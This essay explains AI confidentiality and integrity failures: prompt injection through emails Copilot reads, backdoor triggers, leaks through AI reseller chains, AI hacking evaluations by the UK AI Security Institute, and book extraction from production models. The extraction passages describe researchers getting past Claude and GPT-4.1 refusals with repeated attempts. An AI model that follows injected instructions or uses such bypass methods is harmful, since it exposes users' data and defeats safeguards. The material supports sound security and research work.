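# Data leaks and backdoors in AI systems, and whether insecure computers are a design choice

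## What an AI system has to keep secret and intact

An AI system can leak passages of its training data, as well as the emails, files and passwords it handles while people use it. It can also contain a backdoor, a hidden way for anyone who knows the secret to make the system do something its owner does not intend. Ordinary computers have had both problems for decades, and many engineers think these failures result from design choices and that different choices would prevent them. The AI systems now in question are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it, and the ordinary software that companies build around them.

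Security engineers sort failures by what has gone wrong. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, gives the standard wording. Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", or in plain words, only the right people can read it. Integrity is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction": only the right people can change it. (The triad's third member, availability, means that the system works when people need it, and has little to do with leaks or backdoors.)

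Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) apply both ideas to AI in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In what they call a privacy compromise, an attacker obtains restricted information such as the training data, the model's internals or the documents it consults. In an integrity violation, an attacker makes the system produce output that serves the attacker's goals and defeats the system's purpose. This is considerably broader than the older meaning of integrity, because a malicious email can mislead an assistant into doing the wrong thing without changing any stored file.

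### The path of one request

An employee might, for example, ask Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, to summarize the week's work on a project.

A model's answers depend on its training data, which is the text, images or records it learned from. Developers gather this data from all over the internet because models get better with more of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a very large model could benefit from training on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody reads that much text before a model trains on it. Some publishers distribute a training set only as a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change what is on the pages.

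Training turns this material into weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model behaves. The model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data closely, which is known as memorisation, so the weights may contain other people's secrets. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret. Different organisations may collect the data, train the model and build the product, and the company using the product has usually not observed any of that work.

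A deployed system also has to protect its working data, which is whatever it handles while in use, such as prompts, files, emails, passwords and earlier conversations. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* contrasts these sources with the model's general training. According to Microsoft, Copilot searches the company's emails, chats and documents for material relevant to an employee's question, adds what it finds to the prompt and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. The search covers only what that employee already has permission to open. The model's answer goes through Microsoft's security, compliance and privacy checks before the employee sees it, and the exchange goes into a chat history that the employee can delete.

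While the model runs, its weights and the enlarged prompt are both in a server's memory. Microsoft encrypts the data in transit between machines, but a server ordinarily has to decrypt a prompt before a model can process it. Information can also leak through side channels, which are physical traces such as timing, message size or power use, rather than through the intended output. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who recovered simple neural networks from the hardware's electromagnetic signals, and others who learned about a more complex network by exploiting disturbances between neighbouring memory cells.

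Finally, the assistant may take actions in other systems. Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture* gives the example of a user who asks Copilot to open a ticket in Jira, a task tracker, for the changes listed in the last email from Jim. Jim's text then affects what happens in another system. If the email contains instructions, the model may follow them as if the user had written them, an attack known as prompt injection.

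| Point on the path | What must stay secret | What must stay unaltered | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Private records among the texts | The texts and any labels on them | Control of some of the sources |
| Weights | Memorised passages; the numbers themselves, unless the developer publishes them | Every number | To steal secrets, often just the ability to send queries; to do damage, a way to edit or replace the file |
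| Working data | Prompts, files, passwords, chat history | The instructions of the user and the company; the documents consulted | A page, file or email that the model will read, or access to a machine that handles the prompt |
| Server memory | Weights and working data in readable form | Every stored bit | A program on the same machine, or instruments close to it |
| Tools | The keys that open them | The command and its recipient | Influence over the model's output |

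Microsoft's design keeps the request inside one provider's service. Many companies instead send prompts to a reseller, which forwards them to a hosting firm, which runs a model developed by someone else. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), who works for the security firm Dragos, investigated what happens to working data on such routes. His team seeded about two million prompts with canary tokens, which are fake keys and web addresses that no legitimate system would have reason to use. Each token went to one provider in one request, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. If someone later used a token, Moore knew which route had leaked it.

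He found signs of break-ins at three or more hosting providers. In the worst case, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, thieves took a couple of hundred keys to Amazon's cloud service and tried some of them within hours. Resellers could also read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging features, without breaking into anything. Dragos sells security products and so has a commercial interest in such findings, and a visit to a planted web address proves only that some program read the prompt. The use of stolen keys is much harder to explain innocently. UA.News reports that the provider had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model ran, from which Moore infers that they were copied at the entrance to the provider's infrastructure.

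### Accidents, backdoors and plain misbehaviour

NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines the term as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* page describes it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a stated or implied security policy. The page lists design decisions among the causes, along with software defects and unexpected interactions between systems, so a program can work as its designers intended and still be vulnerable because the design is flawed.

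How much a weakness matters depends on who could reach it. A threat model sets out what the defender assumes an attacker knows, controls and wants. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge, from "white-box" attackers who know everything about the system to "black-box" attackers who can do little more than send queries and read the answers. What an attacker controls matters just as much. The memory attack mentioned above requires the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model. A company may reasonably leave that attacker out of its threat model if it has a server to itself, but not if it shares the server with strangers, even if the hardware is identical. A claim that a system is secure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker.

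Backdoors are one kind of vulnerability, and published definitions of them differ slightly. NIST's *backdoor* entry defines one as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, which would include a maintenance login that a programmer forgot to document. National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* gives a more precise definition from the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, "an intentionally designed vulnerability". Intention is worth keeping in the definition, but "access" fits AI less well, because a backdoor in a model may not let anyone log in to anything. It makes the model behave in a way the attacker chose whenever a particular input, the trigger, appears. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would reveal the backdoor.

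An accidental flaw is not planted by someone who plans to use it, and anyone who finds it can exploit it without knowing a secret. In August 2026 researchers found that 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that offers many AI models through one account, had left 17.6 million files of working data, apparently by accident, in cloud storage that anyone on the internet could open without a password. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with names, birth dates and postal addresses.

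A model can also cause harm without being attacked. It may invent a figure in a summary, or send a document to the wrong colleague because it misread the request. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy does not cover design flaws that cause failures such as inaccuracy without an adversary. These failures can do as much damage as an attack, but searching for an intruder will not reveal their cause.

Accidental flaws and backdoors are hard to tell apart from the outside. InterPARES Trust's *vulnerability* entry lists poor design, incomplete debugging and malice as possible causes of a weakness. Someone who wants a deniable backdoor has good reason to make it look like poor design.

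### Written rules and learned behaviour

Copilot is supposed to search only the files an employee may open, and ordinary software enforces that limit. A programmer wrote a rule that compares the employee's permissions with those of the file. Someone can check that rule against a specification, a document that states what the program should do. If the two differ, there is a line of code to correct. For some programs, engineers have used formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the code matches its specification. Most ordinary software falls far short of that standard, and a specification can itself be wrong, but engineers can still compare the two.

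Suppose one of the documents Copilot finds contains a password. No programmer wrote a rule for whether the model should copy it into the summary. Training adjusted a vast number of weights until the model produced the kind of text its developers wanted, and its handling of passwords is a by-product of those adjustments. Developers therefore can't check this behavior by reading the code line by line against a specification. They can describe in general terms how they want the model to behave, train it further in that direction and test the result. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, and an attacker who plants a backdoor picks a trigger that testers won't think of.

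Vassilev and colleagues write that nobody has information-theoretic security proofs, which hold however much computing power the attacker has, for widely used learning algorithms. They add that engineers adopt many existing defences because they seem to work, and that a new attack may defeat them.

The same paper traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the data separately. But a language model reads everything as one stretch of text, and what it treats as an instruction depends on what it has learned.

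Ordinary engineering still applies to AI systems, because only the model is learned. People wrote the permission check, the storage settings, the logging and the code that turns a model's answer into a Jira ticket, and they can specify all of these like any other software. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers treat the model as an untrusted component and build the application so that a bad output does less harm. A company can follow that advice without knowing what is in the weights, but its assistant will have less freedom to act.

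### Secure by default, and three questions

In the debate about ordinary software, a product is called secure by default if its protection works without any action by the user. *Overview*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, defines the term slightly more loosely. Such products are safe "out of the box", with little or no configuration, and their security features cost nothing extra. The guidance distinguishes this from "secure by design", which means that security is a goal before development starts. Both ideas shift work from customers to manufacturers.

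Microsoft turns on multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password, for organisations that use its "security defaults". It recommends that other organisations turn it on themselves, but some presumably never will. AI services often leave privacy up to the customer in the same way, through a setting called Zero Data Retention that is supposed to stop the provider from storing prompts. Customers who used the setting had to rely on a promise they could not enforce, and Moore found providers that ignored it. According to UA.News, machines at one Chinese AI laboratory visited the planted web addresses for about two-thirds of the requests that carried this setting or a similar one.

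A design choice, for the purpose of judging such failures, is a feature that a feasible alternative design would remove at a cost that someone can state. That leads to three questions to put to every case:

1. Which choice opened the hole?
2. What would another design have cost?
3. What would remain even then?

In the 302.ai exposure, a storage area was open to the whole internet. Closing it would have required an access rule and caused staff a little inconvenience, and the company did close it within about a month of the discovery. Even with the storage area closed, a dishonest employee or anyone with a stolen staff password could have read the chat logs. The company could have removed that risk too by not keeping the logs, but then its users would have had no history to go back to.

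## The argument that insecurity is a design choice

A single access rule was enough to close the 302.ai leak. Some computer scientists argue that almost all hacking has a similar remedy, because insecurity comes from the way people build computers.

1. A physical wall always gives way to enough force. A boundary inside a computer can be perfect, and it costs almost nothing.
2. Software doesn't develop holes through wear. Every vulnerability is a coding mistake or a broken assumption, so somebody put it there.
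3. If a mathematical proof shows that a program cannot do something, no attacker can make the program do it, however intelligent the attacker is.
4. Builders could therefore leave the holes out. When they don't, they have preferred something else, such as an earlier release or a lower price.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) worry about superintelligent AI, and in *Provably Safe Systems* they argue that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible.

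Careful proponents of the argument claim that perfect systems can exist, and that a proof is good evidence of having one. They don't promise certainty, because the software that checks a proof might have a bug, or people might misunderstand what the proof means.

A person can put a flaw into a system without choosing to, as when a tired programmer forgets a check. If there is a choice, it comes earlier, when a company picks a programming language or a way of working that lets such mistakes through.

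### Boundaries and the holes people make in them

For decades, ordinary processors have been able to keep programs out of each other's memory almost perfectly. Watkinson explains how in *Hackers' Paradise*, a 2014 opinion piece. In the simplest kind of computer, all programs keep their instructions and data in one memory, so a wrong address in one program can overwrite another. To prevent this, engineers put a memory management unit between the processor and the memory. When a program requests location 100, the unit adds an offset that only the operating system can set. If the offset is 50,000, the program gets location 50,100. A second program that requests location 100 has a different offset, so it gets a different location. If the unit also enforces an upper limit, neither program can refer to the other's memory.

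An attacker can't push harder on this boundary, because all a program can do is send addresses, and every address goes through the same sum. It makes no difference whether a bad address comes from malice or from a typing error. Watkinson concludes that the mechanisms for a hack-proof computer have existed for decades and that the industry fails to apply them properly. (The sum does assume that memory chips keep the bits they store, an assumption that attacks such as GPUHammer break.)

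But software that nobody can reach isn't much use. Programmers build modern products from parts that strangers wrote, and those parts have to send each other requests. Every request has to cross a boundary, and most systems allow far more access across it than the request needs.

A routine that sorts the names in a user's address book needs access only to those names. On most computers, though, it runs under the user's account. For each file, the operating system keeps a list of the accounts that may read, change or delete it. If the sorting routine tries to delete the user's tax records, the system checks whether her account may delete them, finds that it may, and deletes them. If the routine's author was malicious, or an attacker found a bug in it, the user can lose every file she owns while the access control works as its designers intended.

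The alternative is least authority, which means giving each component only the access its present task needs. Proponents of the argument favour building this in with object capabilities. A program can then use only the objects that another program has passed to it, and passing an object also grants permission to use it. The program can't name a file and rely on its user's account to open it. The address book passes the sorting routine a list of names. The routine has no reference to the tax records, so it can't access them. It could still sort the names wrongly, which is a risk of delegating any task.

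Microsoft's Copilot is in the same position as the sorting routine, because it searches everything the employee may open. A version with least authority would search only a project's folders when she asked about that project. But someone would have to specify those folders, and Copilot would miss any useful file a colleague had saved elsewhere.

A hypothetical table shows how much difference this can make. It lists every program on a computer down the side and every valuable file across the top, with a mark wherever a program could damage a file. With 50 programs and 1,000 files, giving every program access to all the account's files produces 50,000 marks. If each program needs only 20 files, least authority leaves 1,000. The same restrictions can then be applied between the modules inside each program, and again inside each module. If each round removed a ninth of the remaining exposure,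 about 31% would be left after ten rounds and less than 10% after twenty. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. The process also stops at any old program that can't run with restricted access to its own parts.

One advantage of access by account is that it records who did what. After an attack, a company can see which account the attacker used and shut it off. Capabilities are better at preventing damage, so a sensible system would probably use both.

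### Why insecure software sells

In *The End of Cybersecurity*, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gives an economic explanation for why so few people buy better designs, even if those designs have existed for decades. Most buyers have no practical way to judge whether software is secure. They can see its price, release date and convenient features, so vendors compete on those. One such feature she mentions is one-click integration with other systems, which also opens a new hole in a security boundary.

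Suppose a hospital would pay $100 more per computer for software it knew was safer. Two vendors both advertise excellent security, and the hospital thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the more expensive product is safer, so it will pay only $20 more for it. If real security costs $50 per computer to provide, an honest vendor would lose $30 per computer on it, while a vendor that only advertises security would avoid that loss.

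Certificates give buyers limited assurance, because a standard can't cover everything in a complicated product and attackers target the parts it leaves out. A machine-checked proof is harder to fake, because the buyer can run the checker too. But the buyer still has to work out whether the vendor has proved the right property.

Easterly adds that American vendors are rarely liable for security failures and face no enforceable minimum standard. Customers bear the cost of a breach and also pay a separate industry for antivirus programs, firewalls and clean-up. In her view, the United States has a software quality problem, and the cybersecurity industry exists largely to compensate for it.

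Her best evidence is how old the flaws are. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment, accidentally crippled much of the early internet. Since at least 2021, hackers connected to the Chinese state have broken into telephone networks and power utilities through the same types of flaw. An industry that hasn't removed a known type of defect in almost forty years probably knows how to remove it. It's less clear how widely this argument applies, since some attacks exploit flaws that nobody had thought of when the vendor shipped the product.

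### Possible, affordable, adopted

People who say "we could have secure computers" may mean that secure systems are possible, that they are affordable, or that people would adopt them. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

There is good evidence that secure computers can be built, at least for small systems. Engineers have proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, is correct. Nobody has done this for a whole office suite with its email, calendars, file previews and plug-ins, and it isn't obvious that anyone could define "correct" for one.

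The claim that secure systems are affordable is much weaker. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe the human effort behind seL4 as "gargantuan". One experienced practitioner guesses that serious security would at least double the time and cost of a product's first version. That is only a guess, but the reason behind it is convincing. A company that wants proofs can't just use a component downloaded from the internet. It has to write its own or do a great deal of work to prove things about somebody else's.

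Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to lower this cost by writing both the code and the proof. They report that in 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of machine-checked mathematics, and that in 2022 a Meta system proved 82.6%. This progress was fast, but people had already stated those theorems precisely, while a software company's customers usually can't say exactly what they want.

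Adoption can fail even when the protection is cheap. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends passkeys, tested backups, quick repairs and taking unnecessary systems off the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledges that the advice isn't new. He says the tools and standards "already exist", but the urgency has changed. None of these measures requires mathematical proof or a redesigned operating system, yet many organisations still haven't taken them all.

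A young company also has a rational excuse for neglecting security, because it is more likely to fail from running out of money than from an attack, and hackers have bigger targets. If it succeeds, it becomes a big target too, but by then it has a large product built on insecure foundations and enough money to manage the problem without fixing it.

So the fourth step of the argument requires an alternative that is both possible and affordable. It also matters who is choosing, because a software vendor may be able to change the design, while a hospital can often only pick among insecure products.

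### Four objections

**Software is too complicated, and people make mistakes.** Programmers have tried better languages, code reviews and formal methods, among other things, and they still ship bugs. Some security researchers concluded long ago that they always will. These researchers compare bugs to earthquakes in California and prefer to design systems that survive bugs. For instance, if an attacker takes over a brokerage's website, the database of customer accounts should stay out of reach.

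The reply is that only some parts of a system have to be correct. If the sorting routine can't reach the tax records, its bugs can't endanger them. This is a good reply, and it brings the two camps fairly close together, since both want to keep the critical parts small and strongly isolate everything else. It doesn't work for every program, though. A backup program has to read every file, so least authority still gives it access to all of them.

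The specification can also contain mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a system could meet that specification and still let him in.

The gap is even bigger for language models. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the insides of such models look far too messy to verify easily. They expect the powerful systems that people eventually deploy to be mostly ordinary, verified code, which AI would write directly or extract from what a neural network has learned. This was a hope in 2023, and today's assistants are still neural networks.

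**No general method can prove what every program will do.** In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem later extended this to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P in a sealed box where it can't touch any files, then deletes one file if P finishes. The second program would delete a file if and only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

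Proofs of security are still possible, because Turing's result rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A security checker can refuse to run any program it can't prove secure. It will reject some harmless programs, which programmers will have to rewrite in a form it can handle. Dafny, a language that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, takes a similar approach. The programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, what stays true each time a loop repeats, and why the loop ends. Dafny then checks the code against these statements.

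In a related scheme called proof-carrying code, a program arrives with its proof. The sender has to find the proof, which may be very hard, but the receiver only has to check it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for Metamath proofs that is just 300 lines of code.

The difficulty of finding proofs is a more serious problem than undecidability. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a computer has a finite number of states, and infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. Even if they are right, a proof that exists may be too hard to find. Some automatic tools routinely check systems with 10^100 states by representing huge groups of states at once, but even 42 bytes of memory, less than a line of text, have more possible states than that.

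Splitting a proof into parts greatly reduces the number of candidates. If each step offers two options, a 40-step proof has about 1.1 trillion candidates, while two separate 20-step proofs have about 2.1 million in total. But someone has to see where to split the proof, and until now that has mostly been a skilled person.

Easterly notes that much of the code behind critical infrastructure is decades old and has long been too expensive to rewrite. Proponents of the argument would keep using these old programs but isolate each one, giving it only the outside access it needs. They would replace the programs as opportunities arise, much as building codes make owners strengthen old buildings during renovations.

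The boxes protect the rest of the system, but they are less useful for whatever is inside them. If a hospital's patient database runs in a box, an attacker who wants the records only has to break into the database and has no reason to leave the box. Attackers can also choose their targets, so a company that has secured nine of its ten systems will probably be attacked through the tenth.

**People can be deceived.** An employee who types her password into a fake login page can also be tricked into handing over a capability. Least authority limits the damage because she can only give away the access she has, but this helps much less if she is the chief administrator than if she works in the mail room.

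Tegmark and Omohundro take this problem seriously, since they expect advanced AI to persuade, bribe and blackmail people. They want tamper-resistant hardware to enforce precise conditions on dangerous actions, so that no small group can authorise those actions alone. But people have to write those conditions and sometimes change them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest fixed procedures for changes, such as a vote, though voters can be deceived too. Of the four objections, this one has the weakest reply.

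### When attackers needed people

People who argue that software is this insecure have to explain why hackers haven't already brought down everything that depends on it. They say that attacks used to need scarce human attention. A malicious program can be copied to a million victims as easily as to one, but somebody first had to find the holes in each kind of system and work out how to exploit them, and few people are good at that.

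Some of them wrote a few years ago that automation had already removed this limit, citing a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs found and exploited unknown flaws on their own. The claim was premature, at least for general-purpose AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reports that in 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

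They have improved quickly since then. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The network was weakly defended, nobody was watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

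AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures tasks by how long they take human experts, and estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models succeed at nearly all of them.

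AISI then built a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and the fastest attack took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

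The cost of an attack may matter more than the success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per success of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run took 15.4 hours. If the lower cost carried over to real networks, a thousand successful attacks would cost about $168,000.

The results might not hold outside the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were on duty. A Windows feature that protects stored login secrets was also off, which matters because the goal was to steal one. A router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with a bigger budget or some human help.

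Haigh warns against reading Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. This ability will not stay with a few companies for long. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the closed ones.

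Bad software seems to have been survivable because skilled attackers' attention was scarce. That attention is now less scarce for attacks inside a conventional network, which weakens that protection. AISI hasn't shown the same for getting past an alert security team, and its tests don't measure how AI could help defenders. Easterly hopes AI will make it cheap to repair old code across whole industries, which would help defenders too.

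Zero Energy is a weaker test of the claim that secure design is possible. AISI built it on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and their permissions. To win, a model had to recover the scrambled password of one administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines in the company's research division. This is a pure case of access by account, and a design with least authority would try not to have such an account. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September 2026, the same model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not successfully attack any that Irregular classed as fully hardened.

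## Books recovered from language models

The argument that insecure computers are a design choice is strongest for software that people wrote line by line. It is harder to apply to a language model's memory, because no programmer decides which passages end up in the weights.

Researchers often use published books to study what language models memorise. These books aren't secret, but they make a good test because an outsider can check a chatbot's version of a chapter of *1984* against the printed text. But AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so an outsider who gets a phone number from a chatbot may not know whether the model memorised it or made it up.

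In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States.

In the first phase, the researchers gave a model part of a book's opening, typically a sentence or two with the end cut off, and asked it to continue word for word. They moved to the next phase only if one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the missing end. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got past their safeguards. For the first Harry Potter book, that took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

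In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, its output marked the end of the book, or they reached a fixed limit on requests. They gave it no more of the book's text, so any later passage that matched the book had to come from the model.

The output was rarely a perfect copy, so they needed a measure that forgives a changed comma but ignores chance resemblances. They call it near-verbatim recall. A program finds runs of words that appear in both texts, in the same order. It joins runs with no more than two stray words between them and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. If *m* is the number of matching words in the surviving blocks and |B| is the number of words in the book, then

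near-verbatim recall = *m* / |B|

For Claude and *1984*, this is 95,512 / 100,024, or 95.5%. The measure is strict because it excludes the stray words in the gaps and may entirely exclude a passage that the model reproduces in the wrong place.

The table gives near-verbatim recall for ten of the books, based on the word counts that Ahmed and colleagues published.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
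|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | not run | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 3.9% | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
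| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | failed in phase one | 0.1% | 0% |

(The paper's headline figures for the first Harry Potter book are slightly higher: 95.8% for Claude, 76.8% for Gemini, 70.3% for Grok and 4.0% for GPT-4.1.)

The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report the best single run, so the columns are not a ranking of the companies. They also chose mainly books that an earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised heavily, yet most runs recovered 10% or less of the book. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words, and the longest single block in the Harry Potter runs, from Gemini, is 9,070 words.

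The second phase for that Harry Potter book cost about $120 with Claude, $8.16 with Grok, $2.44 with Gemini and $1.37 with GPT-4.1, which stopped early. People have little reason to pirate novels this way when they can buy second-hand paperbacks, but these prices would not stop someone trying to extract private records that aren't for sale.

The failures are informative too. The team also tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel that came out on 31 July 2025, months after the models' training data ended. All four models failed in the first phase, as they should if the other results come from memory and not from clever guessing. (They also all failed on *The Duchess War*, a romance from 2012.)

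GPT-4.1 usually refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text by restarting it at the beginning of each chapter and repeating refused requests, which sometimes succeeded after a short wait. The 4% is therefore a better measure of how often GPT-4.1 refuses than of how much it has stored.

### Why models store whole passages

During training, a model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, 0.99 gives 0.01, and 1 gives zero. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the model is predicting a word from a rule of grammar or a digit in somebody's phone number. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty, and a model that recalled the training text perfectly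 would reduce it to zero.

Small differences in token probabilities can greatly change how often a model reproduces a passage, because the chance of producing the whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.5, it will produce the passage about once in 10^15 tries. If it gives each one 0.99, it will produce the passage about 60% of the time.

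Language models memorise a passage better when their training data repeats it, because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. Bigger models memorise more because they have more parameters to store text in. A longer prompt makes stored text easier to recover, because "It was a" could begin thousands of documents, while a full paragraph usually appears in only one.

Language models that aren't trained to predict the next word can also reproduce their training text. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) examines models that learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text. One of them recovered 56% of randomly hidden tokens but got only 0.37% of the passages completely right.

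*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training text. These are averages for particular models and methods, and they aren't very informative about individual books, because a model can reproduce one novel almost whole and another hardly at all.

### Earlier extractions

Earlier research focused more on personal data than on novels. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) queried GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on public web pages, and recovered hundreds of passages word for word. The passages included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, as well as chat-room conversations and computer code. Each passage came from just one document in the training data. The details were already public, but the same attack would work on a model trained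 on private documents.

After that, companies began to train their models to behave like helpful assistants, which seemed to make training data harder to extract. A chatbot given half a sentence from a web page tends to answer it instead of finishing it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) showed that the text could still be extracted. When the researchers got ChatGPT to abandon its conversational style, it produced training data at 150 times its normal rate. They also recovered gigabytes of training data from models without that kind of training, using existing techniques.

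The longest passage they got from ChatGPT was a little over 4,000 characters, or very roughly 700 words. Researchers later recovered whole books, first from models with published weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports tests of 13 such models, and Ahmed and colleagues then applied the idea to commercial models.

### Was this record in the training data?

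In membership inference, an attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on the files of its HIV patients. An attacker who can tell that her neighbour's file was among them learns that the neighbour has HIV, even if the model never outputs any of the file.

Extracting a book's text from a model proves that the text was in the training data, since a model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on. The text may still have been in the training data if extraction fails, because models don't memorise all their training data and attackers can't extract everything that models memorise.

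Researchers can also mistake a good guess for an extraction. Some had inferred memorisation when a specially optimised prompt made a model produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used the same technique to make a model produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

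Their solution is to compare the suspected passage with similar passages that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia entries from after its training. They score each passage by how likely the model is to produce it, and then calculate

*p* = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the number of unseen passages. If two out of 99 unseen passages score as high as the suspect, *p* is 3/100. A researcher who claims memorisation only when *p* is 5% or less will make that claim wrongly for at most 5% of unseen passages, as long as the comparison is a fair one.

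OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, correctly completed the last ten tokens of 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of passages it had never seen. So about 24% of the apparent extractions were probably good guesses. Ahmed and colleagues are much less likely to have counted such guesses, because they require blocks of at least 100 words.

A model can also memorise a passage that is unlikely to be extracted in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B and certain books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10^-27 can be evidence of memorisation, because the model assigns even lower probabilities to comparable unseen text. Since nobody will repeat a query 10^27 times, they propose calling a passage extractable only if an attacker is almost certain to get it within a realistic number of queries.

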